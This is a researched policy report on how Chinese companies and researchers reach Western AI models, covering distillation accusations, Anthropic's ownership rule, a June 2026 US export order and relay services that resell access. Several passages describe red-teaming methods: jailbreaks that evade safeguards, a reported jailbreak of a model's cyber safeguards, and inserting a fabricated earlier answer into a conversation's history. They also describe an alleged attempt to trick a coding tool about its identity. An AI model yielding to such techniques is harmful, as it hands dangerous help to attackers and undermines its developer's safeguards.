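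Some critics think such exclusions help Chinese developers. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that a later measure, the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's newest models for non-Americans, would draw the world's attention to China's open models. The ownership rule affects far fewer customers, so any such effect would presumably be smaller, but a Singapore subsidiary that loses Claude has an obvious reason to try its parent company's model.

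The rule also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. In its announcement, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies could use distillation to advance their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called publicly for technology sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model in early 2025.

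Anthropic can reply that the rule costs it money. An executive told the Financial Times that it would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Semafor and Dawn repeated the figure, but none of the reports gives a period for the loss or explains how Anthropic calculated it. According to The Decoder, the executive also expected to lose some business to competitors. If the estimate is right, Chinese-controlled customers were still spending a lot on Claude in 2025, which casts some doubt on the view that they had mostly chosen local models.

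The cost is evidence that Anthropic took the security argument seriously, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. A company might give up a few hundred million dollars in sales to slow a rival that could cost it much more later. Kommersant reports another business reason for the November 2026 version, which is that Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to remove customers that broke its regional policy. EconoTimes doesn't mention this reason and describes Anthropic as simply clarifying an existing policy.

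Cook called the ban the first formal, public one of its kind by a major US AI company and expected people to ask whether other companies should follow. OpenAI has not publicly adopted a ban of this kind.

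## Distillation claims, user checks and the US export order of June 2026

To distil Claude, a company writes prompts that exercise one skill, such as repairing software, and trains its own model to imitate Claude's answers. It can also ask Claude to grade the new model's work, then train the model on those grades. Because Anthropic cannot see the training, its main defences are limiting who may send prompts and watching for suspicious ones.

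Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that distillation helps Chinese developers make up for the advanced chips that US export controls deny them. Anthropic offers no test of a distilled model to support the first claim. The second has some support from a former Alibaba engineer quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026. The engineer said an American model can answer a hard question once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training.

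### Why a safety evaluation can look the same

A single distillation prompt can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. The company becomes suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

Safety evaluations have much in common with distillation. A red-teamer may send thousands of versions of one request. Researchers studying whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer ask it to write that reasoning out, and Anthropic has built detectors for prompts that do this to collect training data. Many evaluations use one model to grade another's answers against a rubric, and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude for the same kind of grading. Red-teamers rely on jailbreaks,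 prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the White House has listed jailbreaking among distillers' methods.

Request volume does not distinguish safety research from distillation either. Anthropic's February 2026 figures of 16 million exchanges from 24,000 accounts average about 670 exchanges per account. The 12,000-call red-teaming study in the first section, run from one account, would involve about 18 times as many. The safety researcher's account would therefore stand out more than a typical distiller's account until the provider noticed that the distiller's accounts were coordinated.

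A researcher doing an honest evaluation normally uses one account in her own name and can explain what it is for. A researcher in China who cannot open an official account cannot show her legitimacy this way. If she buys access from a relay service, her prompts may reach Anthropic through the same fraudulent accounts that distillers use. Anthropic found one such network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

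A researcher mistaken for a distiller could also get misleading results. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that providers can also switch suspects to a less capable model without telling them. The warning signs include round-the-clock use, which is also how an evaluation script behaves when left running over a weekend. A wrongly flagged researcher might then measure a weakened model and publish the result as Claude's. The advice is not evidence that any provider has done this to a safety researcher.

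### The accusations

Three American companies complained of distillation in February 2026. In a memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to the same committee in April. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's account, published on 23 February, was the most detailed, and in June the company also accused Alibaba.

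| Accused | Exchanges alleged | Skills allegedly targeted | Published basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions | Account data traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Account data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
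| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and multi-step tasks | None in Reuters' account of the letter |

Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, which draws on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw, also names the targeted skills. The alleged traffic averages 640,000 exchanges a day over the 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could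 easily match.

On 23 April, between Anthropic's two accusations, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. In it, Kratsios accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to distil American models. In the passages Asia Times quotes, he conceded that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals.

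The memo committed the government to sharing information with AI companies, developing defences with them and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposed no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) says that the day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

In September the three security agencies named six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than Anthropic's that it contributed "in significant part".

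### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic's February post contains totals and a description of its methods, but no account records that an outsider could examine. The company says unnamed industry partners confirmed some of its attributions. A Just Security article noted in the spring that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the alleged victims. The article supports sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, so its author had no obvious reason to play down the evidence.

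The September advisory gives the accusations official backing, but some of its dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or merged several campaigns into one list.

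The advisory also accuses Moonshot of using significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June and took the model offline on 12 June because of the export order described below. If Anthropic restored it as soon as the government withdrew the order on 30 June, Moonshot had at most about three weeks of access before releasing K3. That is short but may have been enough, since Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

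The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, repeats the finding that China's progress depends heavily on American models. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to learn why American companies use Chinese models. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, so some of their evidence on distillation may come from the companies alleging it.

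Reuters independently reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

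These papers show that Chinese universities and companies distilled American models, and that some did so openly. They do not confirm Anthropic's totals or identify who controlled the fraudulent accounts. They also complicate the case for trusting university researchers, because the Shanghai team needed only about 5,000 answers, and a modest red-teaming study might collect as many.

### How the accused replied

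Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter in June. Much of the public reply has come from the Chinese government. After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The general denial is hard to reconcile with the papers that Reuters found.

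Chinese officials took a softer line in private at a July meeting in Chengdu, where they told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. According to a US official, they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one reason for the companies' progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

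The argument that distillation is standard practice has some merit. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts, the evasion of its regional ban and the use of Claude to build a competitor. In a commentary on the White House memo, Fudan University (2026) argued that the campaign against distillation reflected American unease about China's open models. That may well be true of the politics, but it does not answer the allegation of fraud.

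### Checks on users and their software

Alongside these accusations, Anthropic announced in February that it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Many safety researchers use the first two, so a university group in a supported country may face more questions than an ordinary paying customer, even if nobody in it has any connection with China.

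From April 2026, Anthropic also reportedly required photo identification from some users. A passport can confirm a person's name and citizenship but not where she works or who controls her employer, which is what Anthropic's regional policy covers.

Another check was in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which contained code meant to detect users who were in China or linked to Chinese laboratories. Claude Code runs partly on the user's own computer, where software can generally read settings that a proxy does not hide, such as the time zone and language. Those settings are only clues, since a Chinese student in Toronto may keep her laptop in Chinese. Anthropic promised to remove the code, and Alibaba banned the tool.

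Anthropic had reason to worry about how Chinese laboratories used Claude Code. The September advisory alleges that MiniMax used the tool to develop its own software and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. But legitimate customers also have reason to distrust software that quietly checks where its users come from, especially if they use it for confidential work.

In October, Anthropic added safeguards to the models themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a "preserved thinking" function that stops users from modifying a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Some red-teaming methods depend on modifying that history, for instance by inserting a false earlier answer in which the model appears to have agreed to a harmful request. Depending on how broadly Anthropic applies the restriction,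 it could prevent researchers in any country from running such tests.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards that limited its use for cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 was available to a smaller group with some safeguards lifted (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

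The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or re-export either model, transfer it within a foreign country or release it to any foreign person. Under the letter, access through the API counted as a release.

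The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States under the deemed-export rule. It covered British as well as Chinese doctoral students in Boston, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Export regulations ordinarily treat permanent residents like citizens, so a Chinese student with a green card would normally have been exempt.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday. That night the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

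A nationality filter would have been hard to build even with more time. Hundreds of a company's employees may use the same API key, and Greenberg Traurig warns that the obligation could extend to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a controlled model. To comply, Anthropic would probably have had to learn the citizenship of everyone whose requests reached Fable 5, including people its business customers had never identified to it.

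The immediate trigger for the order was a jailbreak. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the model's cyber abilities. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China and elsewhere could use the models, Freifeld reports. Although the order came two days after the letter about Alibaba, distillation does not seem to have prompted it.

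Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. It said the jailbreak was narrow, unlocked cyber abilities in only one instance and would have worked on other public models, including GPT-5.5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports these claims but no independent test of them. The shutdown stopped outside researchers from using the public model to check Anthropic's claims.

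Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, criticized the order, calling it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best models from Britain. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would push Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

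### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Researchers who send prompts to Claude receive only answers, and the department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.

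Mayer Brown considered that the models' reported ability to help with attacks gave the department's concern about military intelligence a factual basis. But a risk from China and Russia does not obviously justify requiring licences for Canadians. Legion LegalTech, an American customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

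The government relaxed the order before any court resolved these questions. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version most outside researchers would have used. On 30 June the government withdrew the order.

### Contract and export law compared

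Anthropic's terms and the June order could both cost a Chinese researcher access to Claude, but they worked differently.

| | Provider's terms | US export law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, which can change the terms or make an exception | Congress grants the powers, and the Commerce Department decides which exports need a licence |
| Who is covered | Customers and users, by location and, at Anthropic, also by who controls their organisation | Anyone who exports a controlled item; the June order restricted releases to foreign nationals anywhere |
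| Penalty | Loss of the account and possibly a claim for breach of contract | Civil fines; for wilful violations, fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison |
| Chinese citizen on a student visa in Boston | Normally allowed | Could not receive Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence while the order applied |

The contract puts the main risk on the researcher, who may lose her account, while the order put it first on Anthropic as the exporter, and potentially on any university that gave its foreign staff access to a controlled model. That difference gives companies a reason to block more people than the law requires. Withdrawing the order did not give a researcher in Beijing access, because Anthropic's terms still excluded her.

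### US rules and bills at the end of 2026

The June order is no longer in force, but the Commerce Department still has the powers behind it and could send a similar letter about another model. The July report in The News International described both models as blocked, but it may have reflected the position before the order was withdrawn. An executive order of 2 June also remains relevant, though it set up only voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before the companies release new models.

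Two bills would give the government clearer powers. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to items already subject to export rules. It was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. Its supporters evidently thought the department needed this authority, which weakens the argument that the department already had it.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April, targets people who extract models rather than access in general. It would give the government 180 days to identify them, including the operators of fraudulent account networks, and would create a public list of attackers. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and the president could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved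 the bill on 22 April, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

The US government could blacklist companies without a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to do so over distillation, and in September China warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Zhou found that no blacklisting over distillation had followed by mid-October, and in November Reuters still described sanctions only as a possibility. In their report of 20 November, the House committees recommended penalties for illicit extraction.

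OpenAI's terms exclude anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so a listing could affect safety researchers as well as model developers. If the department listed Alibaba and its subsidiaries, a safety team at the company's Singapore laboratory could lose official access to GPT models.

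## Routes used to reach Western models from China

People in China still use Western models widely. In a May study of the unofficial access market for ChinaTalk, Qian (2026) of the Oxford China Policy Lab found professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the buyers. She based her profiles on informal conversations, so they show what kinds of people buy access but not how many.

The routes differ mainly in who holds the account and whether the provider allows that use. Some comply with the provider's terms, at least for some customers.

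| Route | Account holder | Typical users | Rules it may breach | Confidence in which model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud service | The researcher's employer | Businesses, possibly Hong Kong laboratories | The model maker's regional policy, if it covers cloud sales | High: the cloud company answers for the endpoint |
| Overseas subsidiary | The subsidiary | Staff of large Chinese companies | Anthropic's ownership rule; location rules if staff in China use the account | High |
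| Personal account over a VPN | The researcher | Individuals | The provider's location rule; China's VPN rules | Fairly high: the endpoint is official, but the account may close mid-study |
| Foreign colleague's account | The colleague | Presumably academics with partners abroad | The location rule; OpenAI's ban on transferring API keys | Fairly high, if the requests go straight to the provider |
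| Relay service | The relay operator, or someone whose account the operator bought or stole | Students, developers, small companies, researchers | The provider's terms; Chinese rules on AI services and data exports | Low: the operator can send the request to any model |

### Cloud services

The cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to AI models, including those of other developers. The customer signs a contract with the cloud company, whose list of permitted countries can differ from the model maker's. Microsoft's Azure kept selling OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses after the 2024 block. It was still doing so in spring 2025, from data centres outside China, according to Qian.

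That report is weak evidence of what Azure allows at the end of 2026. The rules are clearer for Claude because Anthropic's November policy applies to Claude whichever cloud company sells it.

| Model and cloud | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT on Azure | Open to businesses in spring 2025; current position unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Claude on AWS, Google Cloud or any other cloud | Not permitted | Not permitted |
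| Gemini on Google Cloud (Vertex AI) | Unclear: Google refers people outside its supported countries to Vertex AI | Probably available: Google says its services are accessible there |

Hong Kong's universities can sign business contracts that individual researchers cannot. Access to GPT or Gemini therefore depends on what each university has agreed with Microsoft or Google, and may differ between laboratories in the city.

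Researchers with authorised cloud access can be about as sure as direct customers of which model they are using. They can name the cloud service and model version in their papers, and other customers can repeat the tests.

### Ant Group and ByteDance

In early July 2026, ten months after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Group and TikTok creator ByteDance, were getting around it. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) lists the reported methods as overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs. Anthropic responded by stepping up its efforts to detect indirect use from China.

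Cloud accounts may be especially hard for Anthropic to police because customers get access through another company, and Anthropic may depend on that company's checks.

OpenAI and Google sell access to some Chinese companies' overseas units, but these customers can lose it, as users linked to Alibaba did at OpenAI in June. A safety team at a subsidiary could lose its access because of what another department did.

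### Accounts that individuals hold

Qian acknowledges in her 2026 study that she used Claude from mainland China over a VPN. She also notes that Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026, and hints that this is partly because Chinese users connect through the city. Singapore's many technology companies could be another reason.

Some people buy a ready-made account. On Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, a month of Claude Pro on an official account cost 199 yuan (about $27) in spring 2025, more than Anthropic's price of $20. Access through a "mirror" site, which imitates the official one, cost 65 yuan. The most popular Claude seller had more than 50,000 transactions, and Qian found many computing students among the reviewers. An official account connects the buyer to Anthropic, but the operator of a mirror site controls what the buyer sees, as a relay operator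 would.

The main risk of using a VPN is losing the account. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and won about 42,000 (10.5%), a discouraging rate for honest users. Anthropic did not break the closures down by reason, so it is unclear how many were for breaking the regional policy. Many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers who registered them in bulk and never appealed.

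A researcher who borrows a foreign colleague's key also puts the colleague's account at risk. If the provider notices requests from Shanghai on a Toronto laboratory's key, it could suspend the whole laboratory's account. Having the colleague run the tests and share the results avoids sending requests from China.

### How relay services work

A relay operator collects many accounts with a provider and issues its own keys to customers. A customer's program sends requests to the relay, which forwards them under one of the pooled accounts and returns the answers. The provider sees the relay's IP address instead of the customer's. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card.

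OpenRouter, an American company, also gives customers access to many models through one connection. Qian writes that such companies, unlike relays, have agreements with the model providers and charge standard rates.

Few relay operators do everything themselves. Qian describes suppliers who register accounts in bulk, rent out foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, provide payment cards or study the model provider's software for ways around its controls. Some recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Resellers buy access from a relay and sell it to individuals. If a model provider shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can appear within hours.

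The security company Team Cymru has since measured part of this market. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later grew to more than 80,000. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two open-source programs by the same developer. The newer program's page listed 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 sellers of relay access, seven sellers of home internet connections that can disguise a user's location, and two account sellers. This fits Qian's description of a trade split among specialists.

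The count of 80,000 servers may include private relays, not just businesses. Qian found that some developers had built their own relays to keep their data away from commercial operators. The larger total may reflect better scanning as well as real growth.

Team Cymru's traffic data are better evidence of use from China. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays hosted in the United States. They uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

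Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this might indicate large-scale automated querying but could not read the prompts or confirm that the traffic was used for distillation. Programming tools could produce a similar imbalance because they often resend long files and the conversation so far with each request.

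### Why access can cost a tenth of the official price

Qian found that relays typically charge one yuan for tokens that would cost $1 from Anthropic, which is about 14% of the official price at about seven yuan to the dollar. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), quotes an advertisement for Claude at 7% of the official price and an operator who had seen rivals charge 3%.

Pooled subscriptions explain part of the discount. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly plan with a usage allowance that would cost far more at API prices, and an operator can divide one plan among many customers. One operator told the magazine that, at its peak, a single account served dozens of people in a day. The lowest price at which the operator breaks even, as a share of the official price, is

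cost of the plan ÷ API price of the usage drawn from it

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator can draw $2,000 of usage at official rates from a $200 plan. The operator breaks even by reselling that usage at 10% of the official rate. At 14%, the operator takes in $280 and makes $80 before other costs. At 3%, the operator would have to draw almost $6,700 of usage from the same plan to break even. An operator who cannot draw that much needs a cheaper supply or another source of income.

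Cheaper sources include the $5 credit that Anthropic has given new API accounts, other customers' unused quotas, and discounts for companies and universities. Accounts opened with stolen or fraudulent cards cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish what share of the supply they make up. Stolen API keys are another possible source. In October, IT之家's *总台曝光二手平台“破解版 AI* relayed a Chinese state radio report on resold access, mostly to Chinese models. In the report, a security expert said that hackers search open-source sites for keys posted by mistake and break into systems to steal others.

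An operator can also cheat customers by answering with a cheaper model than they chose or by overstating how many tokens they used. Some overcharging has a technical cause. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount, so the customer pays full price for the same text again.

Operators may also sell their logs. A relay can store every prompt and answer, and long programming sessions would be useful for training AI models. Several Chinese developers have said that operators use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian thinks prices of 5% or 10% of the official price depend on this income. But the operator who described his pooled accounts to 中国新闻周刊 said that, in his experience, a supply that costs less than a tenth of the official price usually comes from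 illicit sources. He competes with those sellers and considers his own method legal, so he has a reason to blame theirs.

The evidence for log sales is weak. Qian calls systematic sales unverified, but later writes that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". She points to collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They may have come from relay logs or from an ordinary account. Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai criminal lawyer, told 中国新闻周刊 that people package users' full conversations and sell them to model companies, but the article documents no sale.

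### The risk to a red-teamer

A relay's log of a red-teaming study is unusually valuable because it contains the attacks and evidence of which ones worked. If a researcher in Beijing tests 2,000 versions of a dangerous request and 40 get past Claude's safeguards, anyone who obtains the log can pick out those 40 by reading the answers. They could use the attacks before the researcher reports them to Anthropic, and the log may also contain the harmful instructions Claude gave.

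When a red-teamer tests a model through its official endpoint, the provider can see her attacks, but it is the company she would normally warn, and it can fix the weakness. If she uses a relay, the attacks also go to its operator, whom she probably can't identify and who has a financial reason to keep them. Researchers can remove names or passwords from their prompts, but a red-teamer can't remove the attack, because that is what she is testing.

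If a relay sells its log, a red-teamer's later research could also suffer. A developer might train a new model on her prompts and Claude's refusals, and the model may learn to refuse those requests while remaining vulnerable to slightly different ones. Testing the model on her unpublished prompts would then make it look safer than it is. None of the accounts of log sales mentions a red-teamer's prompts, so this risk is inferred from how relays work.

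The evidence that some relays attack their users is firmer. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, noticed while using relays that some returned data in a different format from the official API. According to 中国新闻周刊, her group then tested more than 400 relays and found that nine, about 2%, inserted malicious code into their answers. One broke into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet. Malicious code is especially dangerous in tests of AI agents, where a program may run the code in an answer without anyone reading it first.

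Prompts can also leak from authorised intermediaries. The security company Dragos sent almost two million test prompts through OpenRouter, each containing a unique tracking link or a decoy password or key. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* reported in November 2026 that outsiders later tried some of the decoys. OpenRouter removed three companies that had run models for its customers, and said its own systems had not been breached. Customers of an authorised service at least have a named company to hold responsible, and OpenRouter notified those who might have been affected.

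Even researchers who test only Chinese models may unknowingly reach a Western one. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and returning Claude's answers as Kimi's. Zaobao's *Anthropic指中国AI公司疑将军警内部信息发给美国AI* puts the alleged traffic at more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. If the accusation is true, some people who thought they were testing Kimi were testing Claude, and their prompts went to Anthropic.

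### China's action against relays

On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, warned the public about relay services. The ministry said some relays keep users' data and sell it to model companies, pass off weak models as better ones, or plant malicious code that steals passwords and gives outsiders control of a device. It also objected to relays that send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose personal information, trade secrets or state secrets. The notice appears in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (王, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV.

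According to Jiang (2026) in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, the ministry described the relay market as a mix of legitimate and unreliable operators. It did not declare all relays illegal, but advised people to use authorised platforms and remove sensitive data from their prompts.

The advice to use an authorised platform is of little help to someone who needs Claude. According to Shao, Claude and GPT have no lawful sales agents in mainland China, and resellers of foreign models have no fully compliant way to operate. Relays for Chinese models can get a licence and sign contracts with the developers, so stricter enforcement is likely to leave more lawful services for Chinese models than for Western ones.

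In May, before the warning, a man in Shanghai who ran a relay under the name Guapi ("melon rind") posted that it had closed. By his own account, police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining API access, and he was on bail and expected a conviction. Another operator told 中国新闻周刊 that some competitors closed their services after the news spread and that his suppliers began requiring resellers to hold an internet business licence.

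Operators who bypass a foreign provider's technical controls could face prosecution under China's computer-crime laws, according to Shao. She estimated that an operator with monthly sales of 500,000 yuan and more than 10,000 users could go to prison for three to seven years.

There is less evidence for the closures and police questioning reported around August. *清查AI中转站*, an August opinion piece by 田 in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, describes a sweep against relays for GPT and Claude as already under way. It links the sweep to a national campaign against abuses of AI and lists researchers among those who depend on relays. It does not identify any closed services or detained operators, or give the number of either.

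Team Cymru recorded traffic in late August and was still finding relays in September, so if there was a sweep, it did not end the trade. Without a count from before August, Team Cymru's figures cannot show whether the market shrank.

In October's state radio report, Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, said reselling API access on a large scale without a licence could be a crime. In early November, Shanghai media reported the conviction of a man surnamed Zong who had run a relay for AI-generated images and videos. According to IT之家's *男子用 AI 破解 AI 平台接口* (2026), he made more than 290,000 unauthorised calls to a Chinese company's platform and earned about 34,000 yuan. The court gave him a suspended three-year sentence and fined him 40,000 yuan.

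Zong's case began when the Chinese company noticed strange data and went to the police. It shows that running a relay can lead to a conviction, but not that prosecutors would act as readily for Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither his case nor Guapi's involved charges against the people who bought access.

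## What relay services do to research results

Some customers of relay services use them for published research. Zhang and colleagues, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, have studied the consequences in most detail. They use the term "shadow API" for a third-party service that gives indirect access to official models and operates in regions where the providers restrict access. They counted how often these services appear in researchers' code, then compared three of them with the official endpoints.

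### How many papers use them

The team began with papers accepted in 2024 by ICLR, a machine learning conference, and ACL, a natural language processing conference. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and the team found 92 projects that called a language model through an API. In 21 of the 92 (22.8%), the code contained the address of at least one shadow API.

They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They collected any new shadow API addresses from those projects and repeated the search until they found no more. They found 17 services and 187 papers this way. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers, and most of the authors worked at institutions in regions such as China.

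The 22.8% does not measure the share of Chinese AI research that relies on relays. The 92 projects were not limited to Chinese authors, and they would not include work by a Chinese group that ran open-weight models on its own computers. The 187 papers can't be used to calculate a rate either, because the search started from known shadow API addresses and could find only papers that used them. Estimating a rate for China would require a sample of papers from Chinese institutions, including papers that used official access or no closed model.

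The count could also be too high or too low. An address in a paper's code shows that the program could call the service, but the authors may have run their final experiments elsewhere. Other programs read the address from a private settings file, so a search of public code would miss them. The search would also include papers that used a model only as a tool, such as for grading answers, so the total does not show how many safety findings are at risk.

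Even if published results are accurate, other researchers may be unable to repeat them. All 17 services often changed upstream suppliers without giving customers detailed notice, and four have since closed. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. A laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university ran one of the 17, and its catalogue marked the source of some models as unknown.

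### Accuracy on three services

Between September and December 2025, the team tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. Each offered eight models, three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The team did not test Claude. They sent the same questions to the official endpoints, from places where the providers allow access, and averaged three runs.

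On mathematics and science questions, average accuracy was 9.8 percentage points below the official level on relay service A, 6.5 points below on H and 2.6 points below on E. Some gaps were much larger. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, A's version of Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official one, and its version of DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 39 points below.

E did well, but the team tested only endpoints that E labelled as official. E buys from more than 54 suppliers and openly labels some of its offerings as distilled or degraded, so a customer who picked a cheaper option might have done worse.

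The most consistent failure involved Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The official endpoint scored 83.82%, while all three services scored about 37%. On a set of legal questions, the services scored 40 to 43 points below the official endpoint.

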